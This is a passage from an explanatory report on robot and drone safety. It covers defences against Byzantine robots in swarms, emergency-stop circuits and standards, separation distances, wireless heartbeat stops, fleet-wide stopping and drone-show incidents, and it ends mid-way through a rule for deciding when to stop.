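If every robot can communicate directly with every other, W-MSR can tolerate any number of these bad members below half. A network with fewer connections can also meet the condition. For F = 1, the designer can start with three robots that all communicate with one another and connect each new robot to at least three existing ones. For larger F, the starting group must be larger, and each new robot needs 2F + 1 connections.

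If a bad robot can send different false values to different neighbours, the normal robots must instead form a sufficiently connected network among themselves. For large groups, LeBlanc and colleagues also consider a limit of F bad neighbours per robot rather than F in the whole group. This allows more bad robots in total, but the connections between groups may have to be denser, with 2F + 1 outside sources rather than F + 1.

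Checking whether an existing network meets the condition is difficult because the number of possible pairs of groups grows very quickly with the size of the network. *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022), which applies W-MSR to robot teams, notes that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. It is more practical to build networks that are certain to meet the condition, and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to do this with the fewest possible connections.

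LeBlanc and colleagues simulated a group of 14 members, one of them bad. The bad member drove the others outside their original range and kept them from agreeing when they used plain averaging, but with W-MSR they agreed on a value inside that range. W-MSR still worked when about half the connections failed in nine steps out of ten, although agreement took longer. The bad member could still steer the group to any value within the range, so W-MSR is enough for safety only if every value in that range is safe.

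### Making robots pay for false reports

Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested a different defence on real robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. Up to 24 small wheeled robots moved at random over a floor of black and white tiles and tried to estimate the share of white tiles, which was 25 per cent. Each robot sampled the floor once a second and could exchange data only with robots within about 10 centimetres. The Byzantine robots always reported that none of the tiles were white.

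The robots kept a blockchain, a shared record that each robot stores and that changes only when a majority agree. A program on the blockchain charged a robot 40 tokens for each estimate it sent. Once the program had received as many estimates as there were robots, it averaged them. From then on, it rejected any estimate more than 20 percentage points from the current average. A robot whose estimate was accepted got its 40 tokens back, plus a share of the tokens lost by robots whose estimates were rejected. With 16 robots and three rejected estimates, the other 13 robots would each gain about 9.2 tokens.

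All the robots also received a basic income of 20 tokens at a time, so that each could afford to take part at the start. The gap between these payments kept doubling, so a robot whose estimates had been rejected soon ran short of tokens and could rarely send another.

With no Byzantine robots, the median error was 0.6 percentage points. When nine of the 24 robots were Byzantine, it stayed below 2.2 points. If nine robots reported zero and the other 15 reported the correct 25 per cent, a plain average would be about 15.6 per cent, an error of 9.4 points. Each setting had only five runs with real robots, but 20 simulated runs gave similar results. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points. A swarm of 120 took less than twice as long to agree as a swarm of eight.

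The published cutoff of 20 points does not seem to fit these results. If nine of 24 robots report zero, the first average should be about 16 per cent. Zero is within 20 points of that, so the program should have kept accepting the false reports. The actual settings may have differed from the published ones, so anyone who copies the method should test the cutoff first.

The method can also penalise honest robots. In one simulated run, two sent inaccurate estimates early on, when they had taken only a few samples, and earned far fewer tokens afterwards. A Byzantine robot could also keep its estimates just inside the cutoff and slowly shift the average. Strobel and colleagues think honest reports would usually outweigh the false ones, but they did not test this.

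The blockchain is also too slow for decisions about immediate danger. The robots added a new block of data at most once every 15 seconds, and a machine moving at walking pace covers about 20 metres in that time. Strobel and colleagues suggest that each robot could handle urgent decisions by itself.

### When the bad robots are no longer few

Both defences assume that most robots are sound. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that the blockchain's record cannot be trusted if an attacker controls more than half the swarm. W-MSR fails once the number of bad members exceeds the limit the designer chose.

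An infection could cross these limits quickly. Suppose one robot in a swarm of 24 is infected, and every infected robot takes over one more every five minutes. After 20 minutes, 16 robots would be infected, a majority of the swarm. A flaw like UniPwn makes this possible because the robots that are supposed to outvote the intruder can all be taken over in the same way.

A fault shared by most of the robots could produce a false majority without any intruder. Suppose a bad software update makes every drone but one report 100 metres, while the remaining drone has the correct value of 11 metres. With F = 1 and five neighbours, the correct drone drops one of the five false values and averages the rest with its own, which gives 82.2 metres. Its neighbours drop the 11 because it is the extreme value, just as they would drop an extreme value from a faulty drone.

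The two methods also cannot detect false commands from a hijacked server, because they only compare reports from robots. The commands may carry valid credentials and be the same for every machine. The defence against such commands is access control and a stop that works outside the fleet's own network.

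## How does an emergency stop work on a single robot?

An emergency stop has its own circuit. Pressing the button opens switches that cut power to the robot's motors, whatever the control program is doing. The button may go unused for months, so designers duplicate the circuit's parts and make it check itself for faults. The 2015 edition of the emergency-stop standard is still in force, although ISO began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

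### From the button to standstill

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, a guide from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, describe a typical circuit. When someone presses the button, the following happens:

1. The button latches in the pressed position and opens two contacts. Each contact belongs to a separate electrical channel, so either one can signal the stop.
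2. A safety module, a small controller built only for safety tasks, registers that the current has stopped.
3. The module switches off two relays, which are electrically operated switches. The motor's power depends on both, so either relay can cut it.
4. The motor can no longer produce torque, the turning force that drives the arm. On many robots, a spring closes the brake at each joint and electric power holds it open, so losing power also applies the brakes.

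The movement of the button, rather than a spring, pushes the contacts apart, even if they have stuck together. According to Motor Control Warehouse, a supplier of motor controls, the button must also work however slowly someone presses it.

Current flows through the channels during normal operation, and the robot stops if the current is interrupted, so a broken wire also stops it. If pressing the button switched the current on instead, a broken wire would disable the button without anyone noticing.

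In many newer machines, a function called safe torque off can replace the relays. The drive, which is the electronics that power the motor, stays connected to the supply but cannot make the motor turn.

### Why a separate circuit does the job

The ordinary control program also stops the arm many times a day, but people often need the emergency stop because that program has frozen or is sending the arm to the wrong place. The program is also usually much larger than the safety part of the controls, so it has more room for errors. Hauke and colleagues warn that some logical errors take effect only in unforeseen situations, and that testers may not find them with reasonable effort.

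The clearest way to separate the safety program from the ordinary program is to write it with different tools and run it on a different controller. Manufacturers often prefer a single set of tools because it is cheaper. Hauke and colleagues accept this if the ordinary program cannot overwrite safety signals and those signals always have priority. They forbid linking the two programs with a logical OR, which would let the motor run if either the safety program allowed it or the ordinary program requested it. The ordinary program could then keep the arm moving after someone had pressed the emergency stop button. With a logical AND, the arm moves only when the ordinary program requests it and the safety program allows it.

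Separation also helps against intruders. The Unitree humanoid that Qu Shipei hijacked stopped responding to its hand-held controller. An intruder who controls only the ordinary program cannot hold a relay closed if that program does not control the relay.

### What two channels and self-tests detect

In a circuit with one channel, a stuck contact can disable the button, and nobody will know until someone presses it. With two channels, the other contact can still stop the robot, but a second fault could then disable the stop, so the circuit also needs to detect the first fault.

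The safety module detects faults by comparing the two channels. If pressing the button opens only one of them, the other has a fault. The module can also detect a short circuit between the two channels' wires. Each relay has an extra contact that moves with its main ones. If the main contacts weld shut, the extra contact stays in the wrong position, and the module can block the next start.

Many of these checks work only when the parts move. In Hauke and colleagues' example, the relays switch each time someone starts the machine, about twice a month. The button's contacts may go much longer without moving, so the company must make sure someone presses each button at least once a year.

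Hydraulic and pneumatic machines, which use pressurised liquid or air, have a similar problem. A valve that stays in one position for a long time can stick because its seals swell or fine dirt settles in the gaps. Hauke and colleagues recommend strong return springs and switching the valves regularly, for example at least every eight hours.

Two channels give little protection against a common-cause failure. A surge in the power supply could disable two ordinary controllers at once, even if they are of different types. ISO's standard on safety controls therefore awards points for precautions against shared causes. The example circuit scores 70:

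- 15 for keeping the channels apart
- 5 for well-tried components
- 15 for protection against overvoltage and similar disturbances
- 35 for withstanding the surroundings

Other circuits in the guide pass with 65. Using different technologies in the two channels would have earned another 20.

The self-tests cover only the circuit, so a button can pass them all even if it is hidden behind a stack of pallets or stops the wrong robot.

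### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 sets these requirements. Its current edition came out in 2023, according to CEN-CENELEC's *A new edition of EN ISO 13849-1:2023 on safety-related parts of control* (2023). The standard covers every part of a control system that performs a safety function, including emergency stops, light curtains and gate interlocks.

Engineers rate such a function by its performance level, from a to e, which depends partly on the average chance of a dangerous failure in each hour of operation. For an emergency stop, a dangerous failure is one that would leave the robot moving after a press. Hauke and colleagues give these bands, from the 2015 edition:

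| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in this many years of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 11 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 |
| c | 1 to 3 in a million | 38 to 114 |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 |

The designer rates the whole stop by adding the failure rates of its parts. In the example, the button contributes 4.3 failures per 100 million hours, the relays another 4.3 and the safety module about 0.2. The total is 8.8, or one failure in about 1,300 years, which meets level e. A company with 1,000 such circuits should still expect one to fail dangerously about every 16 months. The failure would cause injury only if someone needed that button before a test revealed the fault.

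The level a safety function needs depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the injury could be permanent, someone enters the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes, and escape is nearly impossible, the function usually needs level e.

Hauke and colleagues explain that an emergency stop has no predefined performance level, so the designer must choose an appropriate one through a risk assessment. Leuze, a maker of safety sensors, says a stop should reach at least level c and that one channel may be enough. That may be acceptable on a simple machine but is a weak choice for a robot that people regularly approach. Hauke and colleagues point out that an emergency stop has to work especially when other safeguards have failed or someone has bypassed them.

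Designers of industrial robots must also follow ISO 10218. In 2025, ISO replaced the 2011 edition of the standard's first part, which covers the robots themselves. Where a standard for one kind of machine differs from the general standards, the specific one takes precedence.

### Three ways of stopping

A robot can sometimes stop faster or more gently if its power stays on at first. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. The current version, edition 6.1, combines the 2016 text with an amendment (IEC, 2021).

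| Category | What happens | Power to the motors at the end | Suitable for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut the power immediately | Off | Yes |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then the controls cut the power | Off | Yes |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and keep their power | On | No |

A category 0 stop is the simplest because it does not rely on the drive. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* calls it an uncontrolled stop, since nothing steers the machine once the power is off. A heavy arm may keep swinging until friction or the brakes stop it. In a category 1 stop, the motors can brake the arm, which may stop it sooner and in a more predictable place.

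A category 2 stop leaves the motors powered and lets the robot resume from exactly where it stopped. This suits a pause in production but not an emergency, because a fault could set the arm moving again.

A weakness of category 1 is that it relies on the drive for a moment longer, and the drive may be what has failed. In a printing press described by Hauke and colleagues, two controllers monitor how quickly the machine slows. If either detects a fault, it cuts the torque immediately.

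A simpler version cuts the torque after a fixed time, whether or not the drive has slowed the arm. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches this timed version to category 1 and safe torque off to category 0. If the timer runs for half a second and the drive fails to respond to the command to slow down, the arm can move at full speed for that half-second.

### Why resetting the button must not restart the robot

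ISO requires that releasing a latched emergency stop button only permits a restart. The robot must then wait for a separate start command, which, according to Control Design, has to be intentional and manual. The rule exists because the person releasing the button may be unable to see the whole robot cell. If the release also started the robot, it could hit someone on the far side, much as the coworker's reset in 2024 killed the 18-year-old inside the enclosure.

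Cells often have several emergency stop buttons, and Leuze says the machine must not start until people have released and acknowledged all of them. If two workers press different buttons, neither can undo the other's stop by releasing their own button.

These rules make a mistaken restart less likely, but ISO states that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start-up, so anyone working inside the cell still needs lockout.

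In cells that a person can enter completely, ISO requires extra protection against a reset while somebody is inside. Unless sensors can detect people there, the designer must place the reset control where nobody can reach it from inside the cell. Otherwise, a worker could lean past a light curtain, press reset and still be standing beside the robot when it moved.

### How far away must a safeguard be?

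A robot cannot stop instantly, and a person walking towards it may keep going while it slows. A light curtain or scanner must therefore detect people far enough away for the robot to stop before they reach it. ISO 13855 sets this separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the formula from the current edition, which came into force in November 2024:

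S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

S is the separation distance in millimetres. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1,600 mm per second for walking and 2,000 mm per second for a reaching hand. T is the time from detection until the danger has passed, normally when the robot has stopped. D_DS allows for how far someone can reach through or past the safeguard before it responds. Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement error or brakes that lose strength.

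Suppose a person walks towards a robot that takes 0.5 seconds to stop after detecting them. They cover

1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm

so the safeguard must be at least 80 centimetres from the danger zone, before adding D_DS and Z. If the robot takes 0.8 seconds, the distance grows to 1,280 mm. An extra 0.3 seconds, perhaps from worn brakes or a heavier load, therefore adds almost half a metre.

A hand moving at 2,000 mm per second travels 600 mm in 0.3 seconds. When the calculated distance is above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate it at a walking speed of 1,600 mm per second. This gives 480 mm, but a recalculated distance must be at least 500 mm, so the designer uses 500 mm. Without recalculation, the minimum is 100 mm.

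T includes the response time of the sensors and controls, the time the machine needs to stop, and a tolerance. If engineers measure T, they use the longest of ten measurements, because a safeguard placed for the average stop would be too close when the machine stops more slowly.

The basic formula treats the danger as fixed in place, but a mobile robot may be moving towards the person. When the designer doesn't know which direction the person will come from, the current edition adds a term S_M for the robot's own movement:

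S_M = v₀T − (d/2)t_m² + (a/2)t_c²

Here v₀ is the robot's starting speed, d its rate of slowing, t_m the time it spends slowing, a its possible acceleration, and t_c the response time of the safety controls. Suppose a robot travels steadily at 1,000 mm per second. Its controls take 0.1 seconds to respond, and it then slows at 2,500 mm per second squared, so it stops 0.4 seconds later. It travels

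(1,000 × 0.5) − (1,250 × 0.4²) = 300 mm

Adding the person's 800 mm gives 1,100 mm before the other allowances.

The formula in ISO's standard does not cover people who are running, jumping or falling, or anyone under 14. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 2 metres in the half-second the robot takes to stop, so the 80 centimetres that is enough for a walker would be too short.

### Why the button only supplements guards and safe design

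An emergency stop begins only when somebody notices the danger and presses the button, whereas a light curtain triggers a stop as soon as a person breaks its beam. Suppose a worker sees a colleague walking towards a moving arm and takes two seconds to press the button, and the robot takes another half second to stop. The colleague can walk 4 metres in that time, compared with 0.8 metres if the stop had been triggered immediately.

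European law sets an order for safety precautions, as Hauke and colleagues explain. The designer must first remove or reduce the hazard in the machine's basic design. Guards and other protective measures for the remaining risks come next, followed by warnings and training. The emergency stop is an additional measure for when these fail.

Hauke and colleagues give the example of a large paper-cutting machine, in which a bar clamps the stack of paper before a blade comes down. Both move so fast that the operator has almost no chance of escape, and an emergency button could not help a hand already under the blade. The machine therefore requires the operator to keep both hands on controls outside the danger zone during the cut. A light curtain stops the blade if somebody else reaches in.

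ISO does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. A stop does reduce the risk on most industrial robots, because an arm may keep moving after it first hits someone. Pressing the stop quickly can prevent a second blow or keep the arm from crushing the person further.

### When cutting the power creates a new danger

ISO requires designers to make the emergency stop safe enough that people can press the button without first considering the effects. Someone who sees a colleague in danger has no time to work out whether losing power will drop a load. The designer has to solve that problem in advance, which is difficult for several kinds of machine.

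If a motor holding up a heavy part loses torque, the part falls unless something else supports it. Hauke and colleagues recommend extra mechanical brakes for vertical movements, or valves that trap the fluid in a hydraulic cylinder. These brakes and valves belong to the safety system, so engineers must include them when they assess its reliability. Magnetic grippers can also drop their load if they lose power, and ISO notes that some equipment, including magnetic holding devices and brakes, may need to keep running during a stop. An emergency stop therefore means stopping the dangerous movement, which can require leaving some equipment powered.

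Holding everything still is the wrong response when a person is trapped, because an arm pressing someone against a wall keeps pressing when its brakes lock. ISO says an emergency stop must not interfere with freeing a trapped person, and allows it to trigger other actions, such as reversing the movement. On the paper-cutting machine, springs lift the blade and the clamp to free the operator. Rescuers may need a way to release a robot arm's brakes by hand, but they must support the arm first or it may drop onto the person.

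A robot's gripper can have both problems. If it opens when the power goes, it frees a trapped hand but drops its load. If it stays closed, it holds the load but also the hand. The better choice depends on which is more dangerous, but a simple power cut has the same effect in either case. Limiting the grip force would reduce the conflict, because a gripper that cannot crush a hand can safely stay closed. The paper-cutting machine uses the same idea. Its clamp presses with less force when it comes down on its own to show where the cut will be, because the operator's hands may still be moving the paper.

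### Humanoids that fall when they stop

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, but a humanoid stands only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If an emergency stop cuts power to the motors, the robot can fall onto the person the stop was meant to protect. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall can hit anything within about 1.7 metres of its feet as it falls. The 80 centimetres from the earlier example would be enough to keep a walking person clear of a fixed arm, but it is well within reach of a falling humanoid.

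None of the three stop categories fully solves this. Category 2 would keep the robot upright, but its motors would still have power. In a category 1 stop, the robot could crouch or sit down before losing power. This looks like the best option when the robot is working properly and a person has come too close. But crouching depends on complicated sensors, motors and balancing software, and a fault in any of these may be why someone pressed the button. If they have failed, the robot can only cut its power and fall. People would then need to stay outside the area where it could land, which is hard to arrange when the robot is built to work among them.

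The older standards leave a gap for industrial robots that have to balance actively. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, and ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around. ISO 13482 covers mobile robots outside industry. Robotics 24/7's *Rethinking robotic safety* lists falls and the movements a robot makes to recover its balance among the hazards that fit neither the rules for robot cells nor those for driverless trucks.

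ISO is preparing a standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1, which covers legged, wheeled and other industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ISO, by June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, at which national experts comment on the text, so manufacturers cannot yet claim to meet a finished standard. Novanta, a company that takes part in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. If the group keeps to it, the standard should appear around mid-2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026.

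Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that keep the public out. It will not cover household robots, military robots, or robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A planned second part will cover deploying the robots in particular workplaces. Until the standard is finished, each manufacturer and employer must use its own risk assessment to decide whether a humanoid should crouch, freeze or fall when someone presses the emergency stop button.

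## How can many robots be stopped at once?

One emergency stop button can stop many robots if it is wired to all of them, or if pressing it cuts off a regular radio signal that each robot needs to keep running. Wiring suits robots that are bolted to the floor, but robots that move around need the radio signal. In both cases, a designer must first decide which machines the button covers.

### Which robots does a button stop?

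ISO calls this coverage the button's span of control and defines it as a predetermined section of the machinery. The designer, rather than the person who presses the button, therefore decides what stops. Someone in a hurry will press whichever button is nearest, and ISO also wants people to be able to press without weighing the effects, so nobody should have to work out which of two buttons stops the moving arm.

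An emergency stop can cover one robot, a zone or a whole plant. Control Design says the coverage depends on the machines and the application. It recommends a stop button at every operator station and a risk assessment to decide where else buttons should go. Common locations include entrances, exits and places where people work alongside a machine.

If an emergency stop's span is too small, a neighbouring robot can still move. On Wanda Holbrook's production line, if the emergency stops had followed the door zones, a colleague who saw her in danger and pressed a button for zone 150 would have left the zone 130 robot running. The span should therefore include every machine that can reach a given spot, wherever its base is.

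If an emergency stop button covers too large an area, a local fault halts the whole plant. Suppose a plant has 20 zones and someone presses a button in each zone once a month. If each button stops only its own zone, this causes 20 zone stoppages a month. If every button stops the whole plant, each of the 20 presses stops 20 zones, which makes 400. Workers may hesitate to press a button that halts everything, and a sudden halt can create dangers elsewhere in the plant. A plant can have both kinds of button, but people need to be able to tell them apart at a glance.

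Zones are harder to draw for mobile robots. A warehouse robot may move into the next aisle between the moment a worker notices it and the moment they press the stop button. A button that stops every robot in an aisle therefore depends on data about where the robots are. If that data comes from the fleet-management software, which assigns jobs and routes, one wrong position can leave a robot moving beside the worker. Stopping every robot in the building avoids that error but interrupts far more work.

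### How silence becomes a stop command

A wireless stop button that only sends a stop command when pressed fails if the robot doesn't receive the command. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes this happening in early tests. A robot went out of range just before the stop command was sent, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received.

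A heartbeat avoids this because the robot needs a regular message in order to keep moving:

1. The transmitter sends a "carry on" message at fixed intervals for as long as nobody has pressed the button.
2. Each robot restarts a timer whenever a valid message arrives.
3. Pressing the button ends the messages.
4. When a robot's timer runs out, the robot stops, and it stays stopped until a person resets it.

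One transmitter can stop every robot in range, so stopping 100 robots takes no more effort than stopping one. The robots also stop if the transmitter's battery dies, just as they would if a wire broke in a wired stop circuit.

Industrial systems can react to a lost connection within milliseconds. *Reliable Low Latency Wireless Communication Enabling Industrial Mobile Control and Safety Applications*, a 2018 paper on portable control panels, describes machines that receive a message every 4 to 8 milliseconds to confirm that the link is working. If no message arrives within a set limit, typically under 30 milliseconds and in some applications under 10, the machine makes an emergency stop. With a message every 8 milliseconds and a limit of 10, a single lost message stops the machine. The machine receives 450,000 messages an hour, so to keep false stops to one in 1,000 hours, the link could lose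 only one message in 450 million.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) tested what a humanoid does when its communication link fails. The experimenters cut the link in four ways, such as switching off the Wi-Fi access point or disconnecting an antenna, and tried each three times. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging for a machine that could fall if it simply lost power, but the experimenters left the rate of false stops to a later study. They also could not calculate a failure rate for the whole chain from signal to standstill, because the humanoid has no equivalent of the monitored power switches that make this possible in the reference system.

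### How many missed messages should stop a robot?

A robot that stops after one missed message may stop constantly, but one that waits for many keeps moving for longer after a press. If a robot expects n messages an hour, each message has a chance p of getting lost, and the robot stops after k losses in a row, then

false stops per robot-hour ≈ n × p^k

This assumes that the losses are independent. At ten messages a second, n is 36,000. If 1 per cent of messages are lost and the robot stops after three losses in a row, the result is

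36,000 × 0.01³ = 0.036

One robot would stop for no reason about every 28 hours, which its owner might accept. A fleet of 100 would have 3.6 false stops an hour, or one every 17 minutes. If the system halted the whole fleet each time, the fleet would be nearly useless.

Waiting for five losses cuts the rate to 3.6 false stops per million robot-hours, so a fleet of 100 robots working day and night would have one about every four months. But each robot then waits 0.5 seconds instead of 0.3, so at 2 metres per second it travels 1 metre before it starts to brake, compared with 0.6 metres.

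The delay also affects other safeguards that use the same link. Suppose a light curtain sends its signal over that link and a person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second. In the extra 0.2 seconds, the person covers 32 centimetres and the robot 40, so the light curtain must detect the person 72 centimetres further away.

Sending messages more often lets a robot tolerate more losses without reacting more slowly. At 20 messages a second, it could wait for six losses and still react within 0.3 seconds. The formula predicts one false stop in about 1,600 years, but false stops would be more frequent than that because messages sent close together tend to get lost together.

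### Why bursts of interference change the answer

A robot that drives behind a steel rack may miss every message until it comes out. Another transmitter on the same frequency can also block the channel for half a second. Doubling the rate from ten messages a second to 20 does not help, because a half-second gap then blocks ten messages instead of five.

The formula can allow for this with one more number. Let q be the chance that a message gets lost if the one before it was lost. Then

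false stops per robot-hour = n × p × (1 − q) × q^(k−1)

The first part, np(1 − q), is the number of bursts that begin each hour. The last part is the chance that a burst lasts for at least k messages. If losses are independent, q equals p and the result is almost the same as before. The table compares that case with q = 0.5, where half of all lost messages are followed by another loss. The average loss is 1 per cent in both:

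| Losses before a stop | Distance before braking, at 2 m/s | Time between false stops, independent losses | Time between false stops, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 m | About 28 hours | 80 seconds |
| 4 | 0.8 m | About 4 months | 160 seconds |
| 5 | 1.0 m | About 32 years | 320 seconds |

These times are for one robot. Waiting for two more losses before stopping makes false stops 10,000 times rarer if losses are independent, but only four times rarer when they come in these bursts. Engineers therefore can't tell much about how a wireless stop will perform from an average loss rate. They need to measure how long the gaps last on site, with the robots moving.

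Bursts also affect many robots at once, because robots that use the same access point can all miss the same messages. In such a common-cause failure of the link, all 100 robots would stop together, instead of one every 17 minutes on average. A second radio on another frequency would help if the robots stopped only when both signals were missing, but pressing the button would then have to turn off both signals.

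### Can a worker carry the button from cell to cell?

A specialist quoted by Control Design recommends considering wireless stops that maintenance workers wear when they troubleshoot live equipment. A worker who moves between robot cells would need the machines the button stops to change with each cell. Beuster, Cammin and colleagues built a portable switch that leaves one cell's network and joins the next (*Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop*, 2024).

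Beuster and colleagues measured 300 connections at each of several signal strengths, using cables and an adjustable attenuator to imitate distance. The switch took about half a second to connect with a good signal, but an average of 2.9 seconds, and up to 5.9, when the signal was barely strong enough to connect. Changing from one cell to another added roughly a tenth of a second on average, because the switch has to close the old connection first. The researchers conclude that, unless the signal is very weak, more than 99 per cent of changes between cells take less than a second.

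Even half a second is longer than the 0.3-second timeout in the earlier example, so the first cell would stop every time the worker walked away. The system can avoid this by releasing the first cell, but then the button controls nothing for a moment, and ISO requires an emergency stop to be available at all times. Beuster and colleagues suggest changing cells only at a safe moment or in a safe area, or giving the switch two radios so that it can join the new cell before leaving the old one. The switch should also clearly display which cell its button currently stops.

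### Stops for driverless trucks, mines and drone shows

Warehouses, mines and drone shows divide the job differently between people, machines and the radio link:

| | Driverless trucks | Mining trucks in Western Australia | The Docklands drone show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what can start a stop | A person at the truck, or its sensors | The control room, or the truck's own control system | The pilot or copilot, or a drone that crosses the boundary |
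| What stops | That truck, unless the site adds a wider stop | All or part of the autonomous area | One drone, several or all of them |
| If the link fails | A button and sensors on the truck can still work | Equipment should shut down to a safe condition | Each drone follows a preset failsafe |

The rules for warehouse trucks are in ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), the final draft of the current standard for driverless trucks. It covers automated guided vehicles and mobile robots, but excludes remotely controlled trucks and hazards on public roads. It treats ordinary stops, emergency stops and the detection of people in the truck's path separately. The testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that the standard assigns performance levels to the truck's safety functions. ISO is revising the standard, and EVS's *Industrial trucks* (2026) lists the 2026 draft.

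The standard allows the control system to be on the truck, separate from it, or both. The choice matters when a truck loses contact with the fleet software. If its emergency stop and person detection work entirely on the truck, it can still stop for someone in its way. These functions stop only that truck, so a warehouse that wants to clear an aisle for a rescue also needs a zone or site-wide stop.

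Someone in danger at a mine can't reasonably be expected to walk up to a moving haul truck and press a button on it. The Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015) relies first on keeping people and staffed vehicles away from autonomous ones. It also recommends emergency procedures for isolating all or part of the autonomous area and shutting down the equipment. The code describes the results these procedures should achieve and leaves each mine to decide how to achieve them. The code is guidance, so a mine may meet its legal duties in another way. ABLIS's *Safe Mobile Autonomous Mining in Western Australia Code of Practice*, a government listing for businesses, still presents it as a way to comply with work health and safety law.

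The department expects an autonomous mine to be at least as safe as a conventional one, even if communications fail. Its list of risks includes lost, delayed, misdirected and hacked messages, as well as restarting a vehicle remotely without knowing enough about its surroundings. The reporting rules prioritize safety over production, so a mine must tell the regulator if a truck fails to stop on command but not if it fails to start. The area may still be unsafe to enter after the trucks stop, so a member of the autonomous mining team should brief rescuers and may have to escort them.

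Drone crews have more ways to stop their machines, but each is less certain to work. At Docklands, according to the ATSB, the pilot could tell the drones to hold position, return to the launch site or land directly below. The copilot had a hand controller with a switch that cut the motors, and used it on one runaway drone. The controller worked only on drones the crew had linked to it.

The pilot's first order to hold position did nothing because the pilot had not selected any drones. The pilot sent it again five seconds later. The software could also show a warning about several drones that the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else. A factory's emergency stop must work without such steps.

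The crew also loaded the show's boundary into each drone before the flight, so a drone could detect a crossing without the data link. A drone that crossed would first try to return, and if it stayed outside, it would cut its motors and fall. The regulator's permit also required a failsafe for a lost data link. The crew needed these automatic responses because the ground computer lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds.

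No option is clearly safe for a whole swarm. The drones could not detect one another, so ordering all of them to return would probably have caused collisions. Cutting the motors is safe only if nobody is underneath. The company therefore required a wider empty strip around higher shows, from 30 metres for the lowest to 70 metres at Docklands. The strip can still be too narrow, as it was in the British show.

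### Why the fleet software should not control the stop

Fleet-management software can order every robot to pause, which is useful when someone needs to sweep the floor. This pause is a poor emergency stop because the software may be what has gone wrong. The software normally runs on an ordinary server, and the pause depends on the server, the network and each robot's main program all working. An intruder who controlled the server could cancel the pause and set every robot moving while people were among them.

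The heartbeat that lets the robots keep running should come from a separate safety controller wired to the stop buttons, not from the fleet server. If one program on the server fails, another may keep sending the heartbeat, and an intruder would make sure the server kept sending it. On each robot, the receiver should be able to cut the motors' power or torque directly, without going through the main computer.

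*ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle for automated driving with two such layers. In the first, a central monitor and the drive modules check one another's messages. If the monitor doesn't receive an expected safety message, it stops all the modules, and a module that no longer receives commands stops itself. This layer can respond to faults that no person has noticed. The second layer is a backup in case the first fails. It removes the torque from the wheels, and a person can trigger it with a certified wireless stop or a switch on the vehicle.

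Separate parts need not cost much. In *Athena*, Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe a rescue robot they designed, whose remote emergency stop uses about €83 of materials. The rotating joint at the base of its arm has an emergency-stop line alongside its power and data lines. The price doesn't include the testing and certification a factory would need, which could cost far more than the parts.

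The stop doesn't need its own radio network if the robots can detect errors and tampering in its messages. In Beuster and colleagues' system, each message carries a counter to show that it is current, an identifier for the connection, a check value to detect random errors, and a cryptographic code to detect deliberate changes. The robots move only while they receive a regular message called a heartbeat, so an intruder who jams the network stops them. To keep them moving, the intruder would have to forge the heartbeat, which requires the cryptographic key.

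An intruder who extracted a shared built-in key like Unitree's from one robot could easily forge the heartbeat for all the others. Designers can give each robot its own key. They can also use a digital signature, which a robot can check but cannot produce.

Jamming is still possible, which is acceptable only if the robots are safe when they stand still. The company can test the rest of the system, with nobody near the robots, by pressing the emergency stop while the fleet server orders every robot to keep moving, and checking that they all stop.

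## When is stopping more dangerous than carrying on?

After drones collided over Lake Eola in Orlando and one flew at the audience, about 450 others were still in the air. The pilot let them finish the show. According to the NTSB, he considered the steps needed to pause the show, the task of recovering the drones in flight, and their planned flight paths, and concluded that carrying on was safest for the audience and the aircraft. He watched the remaining drones closely, and they landed without further incident.

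His reasoning is plausible, because a pause would have meant giving new commands to hundreds of drones flying close together. But those drones were also missing the launch file, which was probably why others had collided, so moving to the next picture in the animation could have caused more collisions. He probably did not know that the show's boundary was also too close to the audience, because the company found that error afterwards. The safe landing doesn't show that he chose correctly, since risky choices often turn out well. The NTSB's preliminary report gives his reasons without assessing them.

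### A rule for deciding

The pilot was weighing the danger of carrying on against the danger of stopping. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm that stopping would prevent, and C the harm that stopping would itself cause. The operator should stop if

p × H > C

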